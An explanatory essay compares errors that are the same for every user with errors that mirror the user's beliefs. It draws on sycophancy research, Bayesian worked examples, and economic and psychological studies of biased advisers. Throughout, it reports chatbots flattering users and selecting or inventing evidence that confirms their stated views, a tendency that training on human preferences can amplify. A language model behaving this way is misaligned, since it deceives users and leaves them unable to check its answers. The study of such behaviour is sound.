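# Consistent errors, user-mirroring errors, and which kind people can learn to detect

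## Two ways of being wrong, and what it means to detect them

People rely on doctors, guidebooks, bathroom scales and, since 2022, chatbots such as ChatGPT, all of which are sometimes wrong. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. The harm done by wrong answers depends on how often they occur and on whether the person who gets one can tell. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy misleads everyone by the same amount. Once its owner has checked it against a better scale, it is nearly as useful as an accurate one, because the owner can subtract two kilos. A friend who admires every business plan makes a different kind of error, because the friend's verdict changes with the plan's owner and can't be corrected by subtracting a fixed amount.

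The difference matters in practice because developers can now train a language model to give the same answer however someone asks. This method, called *consistency training*, rewards the model when its answers match, without providing the right answer. A model trained this way might stop echoing its users but keep making the same mistakes for all of them. Whether that would be an improvement depends on which kind of mistake people can notice, learn and correct for.

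Errors differ in what the wrong answer depends on. A *consistent error* depends only on the question, so it is the same whoever asks and however they ask. A *user-mirroring error* is a wrong answer that the source gives because the user believes it or seems to want it. If the user had stated the opposite view, the answer would have changed. A *random error* depends on neither the question nor the user, and varies from one try to the next.

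### Two users, three sources

Suppose Ana and Ben hold opposite beliefs on five yes-or-no questions. Each asks three sources all five questions, stating their own belief each time. A cross marks a wrong answer.

| Question | Truth | Ana believes | Ben believes | Fixed source tells Ana / Ben | Mirroring source tells Ana / Ben | Random source tells Ana / Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a tomato botanically a fruit? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes / Yes | Yes / No × | No × / No × |
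| Can the naked eye see the Great Wall of China from the Moon? | No | Yes | No | Yes × / Yes × | Yes × / No | No / No |
| Is Canberra the capital of Australia? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes / Yes | No × / Yes | Yes / No × |
| Are bats blind? | No | No | Yes | No / No | No / Yes × | No / No |
| Is Mercury the hottest planet? | No | Yes | No | Yes × / Yes × | Yes × / No | Yes × / No |

You can hardly tell the sources apart by counting crosses, because the fixed source is wrong four times out of ten, the mirroring source five times and the random source four.

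Ana's last question is about the hottest planet. She thinks it is Mercury (it is Venus), and all three sources tell her she is right. The fixed source would have told anyone the same, the mirroring source agreed because she said it first, and the random source gave that answer by chance. She can't tell these errors apart from the answer alone, because the kind of error depends on what the source would have said to someone else or on another try. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the same point about language models: each reply can look coherent when read alone, and the fault appears only when someone compares several replies. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define sycophancy to reflect this distinction. They count only agreement with a false view that the prompt signals, and exclude "competency failures", which arise even when the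 user has signalled no view.

The table also shows that the mirroring source is wrong exactly where its user is already wrong, so Ana can never detect its errors from her own knowledge. The fixed source is wrong about both questions on space, and Ben, who knows the right answers to those two, will see it contradict him. If Ana and Ben compare notes, however, the mirroring source's errors become easier to detect than the fixed source's, because it gave them opposite answers to all five questions. The fixed source gave them the same five answers, and their agreement looks reassuring even though two of the answers are false.

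### Three senses of "consistent"

Much confusion in this area comes from the word "consistency", which is used in at least three senses. The survey *Consistency in Language Models* (2025) calls for standard terms and notes that a model can be internally consistent but factually wrong.

One kind of consistency is giving the same answer on repeated tries. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. They run each task several times, take the share of successes *p*, and score the agent (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. A *resampling test*, which puts the identical question to a model several times, checks only for this kind of consistency.

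Another is giving the same answer to different people, or to the same question in different words. Rabanser and colleagues put rewording under a separate heading, "robustness", and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) makes the same division. A model can answer one wording the same way every time and still change its answer when the question is reworded. The experiments in *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) used deterministic decoding, which removes chance from a model's choice of words, yet up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases drew conflicting answers. Finding such conflicts requires a *cross-prompt test*, which varies the wording of a question or the hints about what the user thinks. An answer that changes with the wording does not necessarily mirror the user's views, though. It may depend on an accident of phrasing, in which case it is repeatable for the same prompt but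 looks random to the user.

The last sense concerns errors that a user can predict. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the line between the cases a system gets right and the cases it gets wrong its *error boundary*. They say a boundary should be easier to learn if it is parsimonious, meaning that a few features describe it, and non-stochastic, meaning that those features separate errors from successes cleanly. For example, suppose a program advises a doctor on which patients are likely to return to hospital. If it always errs on young patients with low blood pressure and never on anyone else, the doctor can learn when to overrule it. This is harder to learn if the program errs on only nine in ten of those patients. Giving everyone the same answer guarantees neither property. A model could give every user the same wrong answers on topics with nothing visible in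 common, and knowing forty of those errors wouldn't help anyone predict another.

Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" differently, to mean that an agent's stated confidence tracks its success. But they also argue that people are better off with a system whose failures they can anticipate than with one that seldom fails but does so in ways nobody could foresee. They take this principle from aviation and nuclear engineering, where specialists model the failures in advance. Whether ordinary users can do anything similar with a chatbot is an empirical question.

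A mirroring source follows a stable rule, which is to always agree with the user. It gives the same answer whenever the same question comes with the same stated belief, though Ana and Ben still hear opposite answers. Someone who has worked out the rule can predict every answer, but not which answers are wrong. For that, they would need to know which of their own beliefs are false, and then they would hardly need the adviser. In Bansal and colleagues' terms, the error boundary is very parsimonious because it depends on a single feature, whether the user's belief is false, but the user is the person worst placed to observe that feature.

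### Noticing, learning, discounting

"Detecting" an adviser's errors runs together three steps, and a person can manage one and fail the next.

The first step is *noticing* that an answer is wrong. This requires something independent of the answer: prior knowledge, a second source, or *outcome feedback*. Outcome feedback is later information, independent of both user and source, that shows whether the answer was right, such as whether a patient returns to hospital. The second step is *learning* the pattern, which requires noticing several errors, guessing what they have in common, and recognizing that the source is responsible for them. The third step is *discounting*, which means giving the source's statements less weight, or correcting them, because of the known pattern.

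Psychologists reached a similar breakdown when they studied how people correct for bias in their own judgements. *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty, Wegener and White, 1998) describes what correction requires. People must be motivated and able to look for a bias, find a possible source of it, have a theory of its direction and size, and be motivated and able to act on that theory. Size matters because people can overcorrect. In one experiment, students read a speech by a likable or an unlikable speaker. Those who were thinking hard about the arguments were not swayed by likability. When the experimenters asked such students to remove the speaker's influence anyway, the students corrected for a bias they did not have and found the unlikable speaker more persuasive.

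Chatbot users get stuck at different points in learning to detect and correct for a chatbot's agreeableness. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had novices solve problems with a more and a less agreeable chatbot. One participant noticed that the agreeable one "just validated my ideas" while the other warned about mistakes, but attributed the difference to their own prompting and so didn't learn the pattern. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment with 2,610 participants, used labels to tell people about the chatbot's tendency. The labels changed how people saw the chatbot and reduced their dependence on it, but left them just as susceptible to its influence. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied discussions among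 ChatGPT users, some of whom had realized that it would validate any position. These users then found its feedback meaningless and no longer knew which responses to believe, so they could discard its answers but had no way to correct them.

The goal is *trust calibration*, a match between how far people rely on a source and how reliable it is. People can miss it by relying on the source too much or too little. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which reports three studies of people working with AI predictions, recommends scoring responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately, because resisting advice helps when the advice is wrong and hurts when it is right. A user who ignores the fixed source avoids its two errors about space but also loses three good answers.

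### Sycophancy and its varieties

The main source of user-mirroring error in language models is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or validate the user beyond what the evidence warrants. Sycophancy is a response to a *cue*, which is anything in a prompt that shows what the user thinks or hopes, such as "I believe the answer is B". *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) also counts leading questions, claims to expertise and pushback against an earlier reply as cues. It calls a response sycophantic only if there is a cue, the response shifts towards it, and the shift reduces accuracy, scrutiny or needed correction. By this definition, warmth is not sycophancy, and neither is changing an answer because the user has produced good evidence.

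Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for a wide range of behaviour. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours studied by target: the user's checkable claims, opinions, traits or emotions. Agreeing with a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia falls in the first category. Calling a mediocre poem brilliant is praise of traits, and telling someone their fury at a colleague is justified is validation of emotions. Open agreement with checkable claims appears in 44 of the papers, open praise in 12 and open emotional validation in 11.

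Only the checkable claims have a clear right answer. For other replies, it is much easier to show that a reply follows the user than that it is wrong, so people get little or no feedback from outcomes. A poet may get a publisher's rejection a year later, but no later event shows how much sympathy a reply should have offered. Results for one variety are also a poor guide to another. Ye and colleagues point to two benchmarks, one testing whether models give way to factual rebuttals and the other testing social validation and framing. Google's Gemini is the most sycophantic model on the first and the least sycophantic on the second.

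Even on factual matters, a sycophantic source can mislead without saying anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, treat sycophancy as a bias in which data people see. The source picks examples that fit the user's hypothesis and leaves out those that would count against it. The user's conclusion may be wrong even though every example was genuine. Since the source gave no wrong answer, the user has to notice that examples are missing to detect the error.

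Of the 106 experts whom Ye and colleagues surveyed, 88.7% agreed that the primary cause of this behaviour is training on human preferences. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training pushes the language model towards answers that score well. If the people judging tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns that preference and training amplifies it.

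Shapira and colleagues work out when this happens. For a small amount of training, the rise in agreement with a user's false belief is roughly β × *p* × (1 − *p*) × *gap*, where β is the strength of the training, *p* is how often the model agreed beforehand, and *gap* is the average reward for agreeing answers minus the average for correcting ones. A model that almost never endorsed a given falsehood (*p* near zero) barely changes, so the risk is greatest where the model already sometimes agreed and sometimes didn't. To see how often the gap is positive, they took factual questions with a user's mistaken view attached, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. On the rest, correcting answers did at least as well, so the effect doesn't always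 occur.

They stress that the judges' preferences favour whatever the user has said, rather than a particular side of a debate. If Ana says the answer to a question is yes and Ben says it is no, the same reward model can reward telling Ana yes and telling Ben no.

### Which is easier to catch?

The argument for preferring consistent errors is that people can learn them. When a system repeats the same mistake, each failure helps people predict the next, and what one person discovers is useful to everyone else. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a game study in which researchers built a failure rule into an AI teammate. Players who understood the rule positioned their own units so that it was never triggered.

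The opposing argument is that a user can expose a mirroring error just by asking again as if they held the opposite view. The answer flips, and the user needs neither an expert nor outcome feedback to see it. This test never exposes a consistent error because the answer stays the same, and each repetition can look like confirmation.

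## What an ideal reasoner could learn from each source

We can compare these two arguments by imagining a user who never reasons badly. This ideal user has some degree of confidence in each belief and updates it by Bayes' rule, the formula for how much a piece of evidence should change that confidence. If even this user can't detect a certain kind of error, telling real people to think harder won't help them detect it. But real people may also miss errors that the ideal user would catch.

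### Two sources with the same accuracy

Suppose a user is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and consults two sources, each of which is right on 80%. The fixed source is wrong 20% of the time whether the user is right or wrong. The mirroring source repeats the user's answer on two thirds of questions and gives the correct answer on the rest. It is therefore right on 80% of questions, made up of the 33.3% where it gives the correct answer regardless of the user's belief and the 46.7% where it repeats a correct belief (70% of two thirds).

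| Out of 100 questions | Fixed source | Mirroring source |
|---|---|---|
| User right, source right | 56 | 70 |
| User wrong, source wrong | 6 | 20 |
| User right, source wrong | 14 | 0 |
| User wrong, source right | 24 | 10 |

When the user and the source are both wrong on a yes-or-no question, they give the same answer, so the first two rows add up to the rate of agreement. Out of every 100 questions, the fixed source agrees with the user on 62 and the mirroring source on 90. The user is right in 56 of the 62 agreements with the fixed source (about 90%) and in 70 of the 90 with the mirroring source (about 78%). Of the fixed source's 20 errors, 14 (70%) contradict a user who is right, while none of the mirroring source's errors do.

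The mirroring source contradicts the user on only 10 questions and is right every time, while the fixed source contradicts the user on 38 and is right on 24 of them. A user who always adopts the source's answer gets 80 right with either source.

If the user can check every disagreement in a reliable reference book, the two sources lead to different results. With the fixed source, this takes 38 checks, which correct 14 of the source's errors and 24 of the user's, and the user ends up right on 94 questions. With the mirroring source, it takes 10 checks, all of which confirm the source's answer, and the user stays at 80. The other 20 errors are among the 90 questions on which the user and the source agreed. Checking only disagreements also produces a misleading track record, in which the fixed source was right in 63% of the checked cases and the mirroring source in all of them.

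These results depend heavily on the assumption that the fixed source's errors are independent of the user's. A language model that learned from what people write may share their misconceptions. If all 20 of the fixed source's errors fell on questions that the user also gets wrong, its column in the table would be identical to the mirroring source's. The fixed source's advantage in the example therefore comes from making different errors from the user, which a source may not do even if it gives everyone the same answers.

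### What knowing the pattern is worth

Suppose someone tells the user exactly where each source goes wrong. With the fixed source, the user can reverse the 20 wrong answers and get all 100 right. If the user knows only that the 20 errors all lie in one topic of 25 questions, reversing every answer on that topic still gets 95 right. Reversal works less well when questions have more than two options, because ruling out one of four answers leaves three.

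In *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, the economists Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014) draw a similar distinction for biased news. If an outlet reports a true number plus a constant, a reader who knows the constant can recover the number. If the outlet sometimes reports the opposite of a yes-or-no fact, and readers can't tell when, some of the information is lost. They add that readers may not know the constant, and that even a constant bias does harm if readers take the reports at face value.

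Knowing the mirroring source's pattern does not let the user correct any of its errors. Suppose the user knows exactly which 67 answers are echoes. The user has only their own belief to rely on for those, and it is right 70% of the time, which gives about 47 correct answers. Adding the 33 true answers brings the total back to 80. The user does learn that 33 answers are certain and 67 need checking. But an echo depends only on the user's own belief, so it contains no information for the user to recover.

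Asking again while claiming the opposite belief would flip only the 67 echoes, but it wouldn't show which of the two answers is right. Withholding one's belief may show this, if the source uses its own information when it has nothing to echo. In the example, it would then answer every question correctly. A real model would make other errors, so hiding one's view from a mirroring source may only turn it into a fixed or random source of unknown accuracy.

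### Why agreement can't identify the source

A user who doesn't know which kind of source they have might try to work it out from how often it agrees with them. If the user is right with probability *u* and an independent source is right with probability *a*, the two agree with probability *ua* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *a*). A user who knows that *u* is 70% and sees the fixed source agree 62% of the time can solve for *a* and correctly get 80%.

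For the mirroring source, which agrees with the user 90% of the time, the same calculation gives an impossible accuracy of 150%. An independent source can't agree more than 70% of the time with a user who is right 70% of the time, because even a perfect source would disagree with all of the user's mistakes. The user can conclude that the source is either echoing them or sharing their errors, but can't tell which from these figures.

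However, only users who know how often they are wrong can see this warning. Suppose a user is right 70% of the time but believes the figure is 95%. To this user, 90% agreement implies that the mirroring source is right about 94% of the time, while the fixed source's 62% agreement implies an accuracy of about 63%. Both sources are actually right 80% of the time, but the overconfident user rates the mirroring source far above the one with independent errors. Psychologists have tested whether people use agreement as a stand-in for accuracy, but this inference can mislead even someone whose logic is sound.

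*Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) models people who hear reports on one issue after another and never learn the truth about any of them. They can only compare the reports with their own conclusions, which they draw from experience or reasoning. If those conclusions are noisy but unbiased, and people know how noisy, they come to trust each source as much as it deserves. But if the conclusions are even slightly biased and people think they aren't, they can come to trust an unreliable source that shares their bias more than an accurate, neutral one.

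This is because people with noisy judgement have to infer a lot from weak correlations. Suppose someone's own conclusions have a correlation of 0.1 with the truth. A perfect source's reports will then have a correlation of only 0.1 with those conclusions, and a worthless source's will have none unless it shares the person's bias. If it does, a correlation of only 0.05 with the person's conclusions is enough to make it look halfway between worthless and perfect.

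This result counts against the idea that people will learn consistent errors if given time. The biased sources in the model lean the same way whoever is listening, and people hear them indefinitely, yet people still misjudge how much to trust them. Hearing a wider range of sources doesn't reliably help either, since people who hear every source can disagree about as much as people who hear only their own side. The result depends on people thinking their own reasoning is unbiased. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang cite a large psychological literature in support of this assumption, and they show that the main results still hold if people allow for a little bias in themselves. *Mutual Admiration Clubs* (Suen, 2008) applies similar logic to the choice of company. People judge who is well informed by what they already believe, so they sort themselves into like-minded groups, each convinced that it is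 the better informed.

Outcome feedback would expose these errors, but people have little reason to seek it where they feel sure. Suppose a mistake costs $100 and looking up the answer costs $15. A user who takes the mirroring source for an independent one will be 90% confident after it agrees. The user then expects to lose only $10 on average by skipping the check, and so skips it. The true chance of error is 22%, so the average loss is $22 and the check would have been worth paying for. Even a diligent user can make this mistake, because the source's agreement makes the check seem like a waste of money.

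### A flattering chatbot and a rational user

The examples so far treat each question separately, but errors can build on each other in a long conversation about one question. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models this process to try to explain cases in which people become highly confident of outlandish beliefs after long exchanges with a chatbot.

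Their imaginary user wants to know whether some claim is true, for instance that vaccines are safe. In the simulations it is true, and the user starts out undecided, at 50%. Each round of conversation has four moves:

1. The user states an opinion, which the model draws at random according to the user's current belief. Someone who is 60% convinced that vaccines are dangerous says so in 60% of rounds.
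2. The chatbot privately gathers two facts that bear on the question. Each fact has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2 in 5 chance of pointing away from it. The chatbot doesn't know the truth.
3. The chatbot chooses what to report. When it is impartial, it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it accurately. When it is sycophantic, it reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, and makes something up if necessary.
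4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The *sycophancy rate* is the chance that the chatbot takes the sycophantic option in a given round. Chandra and colleagues tried eleven rates, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each. They counted in how many conversations the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood at any point. With these numbers, each reported fact multiplies or divides the user's odds by 1.5, so the user has to hear twelve more facts on the false side than on the true side to reach 99%.

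They began with a *naive* user, who reasons perfectly but assumes that the chatbot is impartial. If the chatbot is impartial, this user almost never becomes sure of the falsehood. If it is always sycophantic, half of these users do, because it selects or invents evidence to suit them and can push them in either direction. Even a sycophancy rate of 0.1 raises the risk significantly above the impartial baseline. This happens through a feedback loop in which a user who happens to say "dangerous" early on hears support for it, becomes more likely to say it again, and then hears more support.

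A *fact-bound* chatbot, which can select facts but not invent them, does less damage but still does some. An impartial chatbot reports a fact that supports the false belief 40% of the time. A sycophantic one choosing between two facts can find at least one that supports the false belief 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). So when the user voices that belief, most of the facts the sycophantic chatbot reports support it, even though they are all true.

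Warning the user helps more, but it doesn't solve the problem. Chandra and colleagues' *informed* user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and how such a chatbot chooses its replies, but not how often it is sycophantic. The user starts by treating every rate of sycophancy as equally likely, then learns about the rate and the question together. On average, informed users learned roughly how sycophantic their chatbot was, and they were much safer than naive users at every rate. At rates from 0.1 to 0.5, they still became sure of the falsehood significantly more often than the baseline. From 0.6 upwards the risk fell, because such frequent flattery is easy to spot. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement that put leading models' sycophancy rates between 50% and 70%, a range that includes both the dangerous rates and the more obvious ones.

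Detecting the sycophancy doesn't help these users find the truth. When the chatbot is highly sycophantic, they learn to ignore it and stay close to 50%, where they began.

When the two remedies are combined, informed users are misled more by the fact-bound chatbot than by the one that makes things up. Their risk with the fact-bound chatbot is significantly above the baseline from a sycophancy rate of 0.2 and keeps rising with the rate. Chandra and colleagues suspect that carefully selecting facts leaves fainter statistical traces than inventing things does. Stopping a chatbot from stating falsehoods may therefore make its remaining sycophancy harder to detect.

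They also ran a comparison chatbot that, at the same rates, reports a randomly chosen invented fact regardless of what the user has said. Sycophancy misled naive users more often than random fabrication did at every rate above zero. The same was generally true for informed users until the rate reached about 0.8, above which random fabrication was harder to detect than sycophancy. An informed user can notice that sycophantic replies track their own messages, but random replies have no such pattern, and at such high rates the user rarely hears a genuine fact to compare them with.

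This comparison tests mirroring errors against random ones, which favour the true side as often as the false one. Chandra and colleagues did not simulate a chatbot with a consistent error, which would push every user towards the same falsehood.

They describe their ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist, but that limit holds only for people who follow the model's rules. The simulated users always say what they think. They never state the opposite opinion to see how the chatbot responds, ask a neutral question, consult anyone else or find out how things turned out. An ordinary person can do all of these and so might do better than the ideal user, although some real users have suspected their chatbot of flattery and carried on regardless. The measure of harm is also broad, since it includes users who reach 99% confidence in the falsehood and later recover.

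### Adding a consistently biased chatbot

The missing case is simple enough to work out by hand with the same numbers. In some share of rounds, a chatbot tells everyone that the evidence shows vaccines are dangerous, whatever each person has said, and in the other rounds it is impartial. As before, vaccines are in fact safe.

For naive users, this chatbot can be worse than the sycophantic one, which misleads at most half of them. The share of its reports that support the falsehood is 0.4 plus 0.6 times its rate of bias, which exceeds one half when the rate exceeds one in six. Above that rate, every naive user ends up believing the falsehood if the conversation is long enough.

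A user who knows both the direction and the size of the bias can correct for it completely. Suppose the chatbot is biased toward reporting that vaccines are dangerous in half of all rounds. Then 70% of its reports will indicate danger if vaccines are safe, and 80% if they are dangerous. The user can learn which is true by counting enough reports to tell 70% from 80%.

A user who knows the direction of the chatbot's bias but not its size can't learn from its reports alone whether vaccines are safe. Reports of danger would make up 70% of the total if vaccines were safe and the chatbot were biased half of the time, but also if vaccines were dangerous and it were biased a quarter of the time. However long the conversation goes on, the user can't tell which is true without outside information, such as one case in which the true answer later came out.

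The sycophantic chatbot is different, because a user can measure its bias from inside the conversation by voicing both opinions. Suppose it is sycophantic half of the time, and 70% of its reports support danger when the user says "dangerous" but only 20% do when the user says "safe". The gap of 50 percentage points is the sycophancy rate. The other half of the reports are honest, and they must include the 20% that support danger even when the user says "safe". So 40% of the honest reports point to danger, which is the proportion to expect if vaccines are safe.

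Chandra and colleagues' informed users could in principle make this calculation, but they voice both opinions only while undecided. Someone who is 95% convinced that vaccines are dangerous says so in 95% of rounds, and so rarely sees the replies that would expose the flattery. In this model, mirroring is easier to detect without outside help than consistent bias is, but only for users willing to say things they don't believe. Once someone has measured the consistent bias, however, the consistently biased source becomes the more useful of the two.

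Most users will not know how biased a source is, and the same problem arises with public information. Richard Suen (2025), in *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation*, shows that rational people who are uncertain and disagree about a source's bias can go on disagreeing about the facts even though they all receive the same reports.

### When a known bias is useful

Some political scientists have gone further and argued that a biased adviser can be better than a neutral one. Randall Calvert's classic paper *The Value of Biased Information* (1985) showed that a rational decision maker may do well to choose biased advice, even if it is no easier to get than neutral advice.

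Suppose a leader is 75% sure that a military intervention would be wise. A neutral adviser is right 70% of the time, whether or not it is wise. If this adviser says "don't", the leader's confidence falls to 56%, which still favours going ahead, so the advice is of no use because it can never change the decision. A hawkish adviser recommends intervention in 95% of the cases where it is wise and in 55% of those where it isn't. Giving equal weight to the two kinds of case, this adviser is also right 70% of the time. But if the hawk says "don't", the leader's confidence falls to 25%, and the leader calls off the intervention. Following the hawk's advice raises the leader's chance of a correct decision from 75% to 82.5%.

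In *When biased advice is a good thing*, Myers (1998) applies this argument to foreign policy. An unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn leaders of dangers in a proposal in a way that a neutral adviser's can't.

The argument requires the adviser to lean consistently in one direction and the leader to know which direction that is. If the adviser instead leans whichever way the leader does, the surprising "don't" becomes rare, but it is still useful. In the 70% and 80% example, the mirroring source was right on all 10 questions where it contradicted the user. A warning from a source that usually mirrors the user deserves to be taken very seriously, but the user in that example would receive one for only a third of their mistakes.

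Only some kinds of bias can help. As Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone explain, Calvert's argument applies when an adviser has to reduce complicated information to a short recommendation, and the bias settles which way the adviser goes in borderline cases. The argument is no reason to value an adviser who misreports facts, such as a chatbot that tells everyone Mercury is the hottest planet, because a rational listener would always prefer the correct facts.

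Calvert's result gives the leader a good reason to choose an adviser who shares their leaning. The hawk helped because the leader already leaned towards intervention. Suppose a dovish adviser of the same overall accuracy says "don't" in 95% of the cases where intervention is unwise and in 55% of those where it is wise. After hearing "don't", the leader would still be 63% confident that intervention is wise, and would go ahead. Wing Suen finds in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs* (2004) that people who choose advisers this way mostly hear what they already thought, even when they are rational and nobody flatters them. They learn more slowly, and if information takes money or effort to get, their initial bias can last forever.

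### Why advisers learn to echo

Whether an adviser's errors are fixed or mirroring depends partly on how people reward advice. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) explains why workers conform to their supervisors' opinions when the firm has to judge their performance subjectively. As *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes the model, a boss has a rough idea of some number, such as the best setting for a machine, and a worker who puts in effort can estimate it better. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can judge the worker's estimate only by how close it comes to the boss's own. The worker then benefits from finding out what the boss thinks and repeating it, which tells the boss nothing new.

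The boss in this model gets flattery without wanting it. People who compare a language model's answers in RLHF are in a similar position whenever they can't check the facts and must judge by what sounds right to them.

Prendergast concludes that firms may do best to give up incentive pay, accepting less effort in exchange for more honesty. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute that firms must make this trade-off, showing that under an optimal contract the worker both makes the effort and reports truthfully. If they are right, yes-men result from badly designed rewards rather than from subjective judgement itself. Their result is theoretical, and real firms may not write optimal contracts.

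The Overcoming Bias post also objects that real bosses of yes-men usually make their opinions plain, whereas the model predicts that they would keep them secret until the report is in, because revealing them removes the worker's reason to investigate. The post suggests that these bosses have superiors who judge them partly by whether their staff agree with them, so they gain from agreement even when it contains no information. They may therefore not want to hide their views, although doing so is the obvious way to prevent workers from echoing them.

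In Prendergast's model, the boss rewards agreement for lack of better information. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro showed in 2006 that agreement can also be real evidence of quality. In a simple version set out by Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, some news outlets are excellent and always report the truth. Ordinary ones have evidence that is right with probability *q* and can report what they like. A reader believes with probability *p* that the answer to some question is yes, and doesn't know which type of outlet they are reading.

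Suppose a reader is 80% sure the answer is yes and thinks the outlet is equally likely to be excellent or ordinary. Ordinary outlets have evidence that is right 70% of the time, and we assume for now that they report it honestly. If the outlet says yes, the reader's probability that it is excellent rises to 56%. If it says no, that probability falls to 34%. This is rational, because the answer is probably yes, so an outlet that says no is more likely to have made a mistake.

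An ordinary outlet that cares about its reputation will therefore be tempted to say yes when its evidence says no. It can't always do so, because readers would then learn that only an excellent outlet ever says no. The two pressures balance when the outlet suppresses a share of its unwelcome evidence equal to

(2*p* − 1)(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)].

The share is 47% with a reader who is 80% sure and 71% with one who is 90% sure, so surer readers hear less that might change their minds. Outlets with better evidence distort less, which suggests that an adviser has the most incentive to echo people's views on the subjects it knows least about. The distortion persists even though readers in the model understand all of this, much as sycophancy still misleads Chandra and colleagues' informed users.

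The model assumes that an outlet can't commit in advance to honest reporting and that readers are unlikely to learn the truth before they judge the outlet. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that distortion shrinks as readers become more likely to learn the truth and disappears when they are certain to learn it. They used this to explain why news is less biased about sport, weather and election results than about the effects of government spending or climate change.

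The outlet's readers all start with the same belief, so an error it makes to please them is the same for all of them, and anyone who later learns the truth can catch it on everyone's behalf. Unlike a newspaper, which has to print one edition for all its readers, a chatbot writes a separate answer for each user, so what one user later finds out about their answer won't correct another user's.

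## Research on human advisers, bias and flattery

An ideal reasoner who knows the direction and size of an adviser's bias can correct for it completely. Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people do so with human advisers. In 1978 Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken drew a distinction close to the one between consistent and user-mirroring errors. A speaker with a *knowledge bias* has a skewed view of the facts, for example because of their background or because they have seen only part of the evidence. A *reporting bias* is an unwillingness to give an accurate account, for example because the audience would dislike it or because the speaker is extremely polite.

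### A skewed view and a tailored message

*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes an experiment in which participants read about a small town whose main company had to change how it disposed of its waste. Major changes might cause the company financial trouble, while gradual ones might permanently pollute the local river. The description left readers neutral. They then read part of a campaign speech in which a lawyer running for mayor took the environmental side.

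Readers expected a knowledge bias when they were told about the lawyer's past ties to either industry or environmental groups. They expected a reporting bias when they were told about the audience, which was either company workers or a mix of environmentalists and business people who depended on tourism.

Readers judged the lawyer sincere but thought the lawyer had a skewed view of the issue when the speech fitted the lawyer's past, and judged the lawyer insincere when it fitted the audience's wishes. In both cases, they considered the position less valid and were less persuaded by it than when the same position went against the expected bias.

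The explanation comes from the psychologist Harold Kelley's work on how people infer causes. A speaker may take a position because of their own character, because of the situation or because the facts support it. If an environmental lawyer defends the river, the lawyer's background already explains the position, so readers give less credit to the facts. If an industry lawyer defends it, readers infer that the facts were strong enough to overcome a background that favors the other side. A hawkish adviser's warning against war is valuable for the same reason.

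Wood lists several other studies in which speakers who defied expectations seemed more honest and were more persuasive. The evidence that an expected bias hurts a speaker is weaker. In a 1968 study by Koeske and Crano, speakers who said what people expected of them lost a little credibility, but they were as persuasive as speakers about whom listeners had no expectations. Wood also suggests that defying expectations may not help when a speaker's position is very far from the listener's own. The listener may not find it plausible that the facts led the speaker to that position, and may suspect bias whatever the speaker's background.

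Knowledge bias partly resembles consistent error, because a lawyer who has misread the evidence will mislead every audience in the same way. But listeners can guess the direction of a knowledge bias from the speaker's history, whereas a chatbot can give everyone the same wrong answers on unrelated topics for no visible reason. Reporting bias partly resembles user-mirroring error, because the speaker would change the message for a different audience. But reporting bias implies that the speaker believes one thing and says another, while a mirroring source may have no view of its own.

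The lawyer was also trying to please people other than the readers. The readers could see that a speech to environmentalists praised environmental protection, and they had no stake in believing it. A chatbot user has to judge answers tailored to them, which makes the tailoring harder to see.

### Biased or dishonest?

Researchers on persuasion often treated bias as a form of untrustworthiness, although knowledge bias, unlike reporting bias, does not make a speaker look dishonest. Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020) define bias as skewed perception and untrustworthiness as dishonesty. They found that seeming biased makes a source less credible and persuasive, even after accounting for how honest, expert and likable it seems. A grandparent who calls a grandchild the best pianist in the school may be entirely honest, but a listener still has reason to doubt the claim. Laura Wallace told Courthouse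 News that a credible source has to be objective as well as honest and knowledgeable.

In separate experiments on speakers who switch sides, the same three psychologists found that people expect a biased source to keep supporting the same position, but don't expect this of a dishonest source, which might say anything. A switch by a biased source therefore surprises people. This surprise can make the new position more persuasive, since listeners suppose that the source had a good reason to change.

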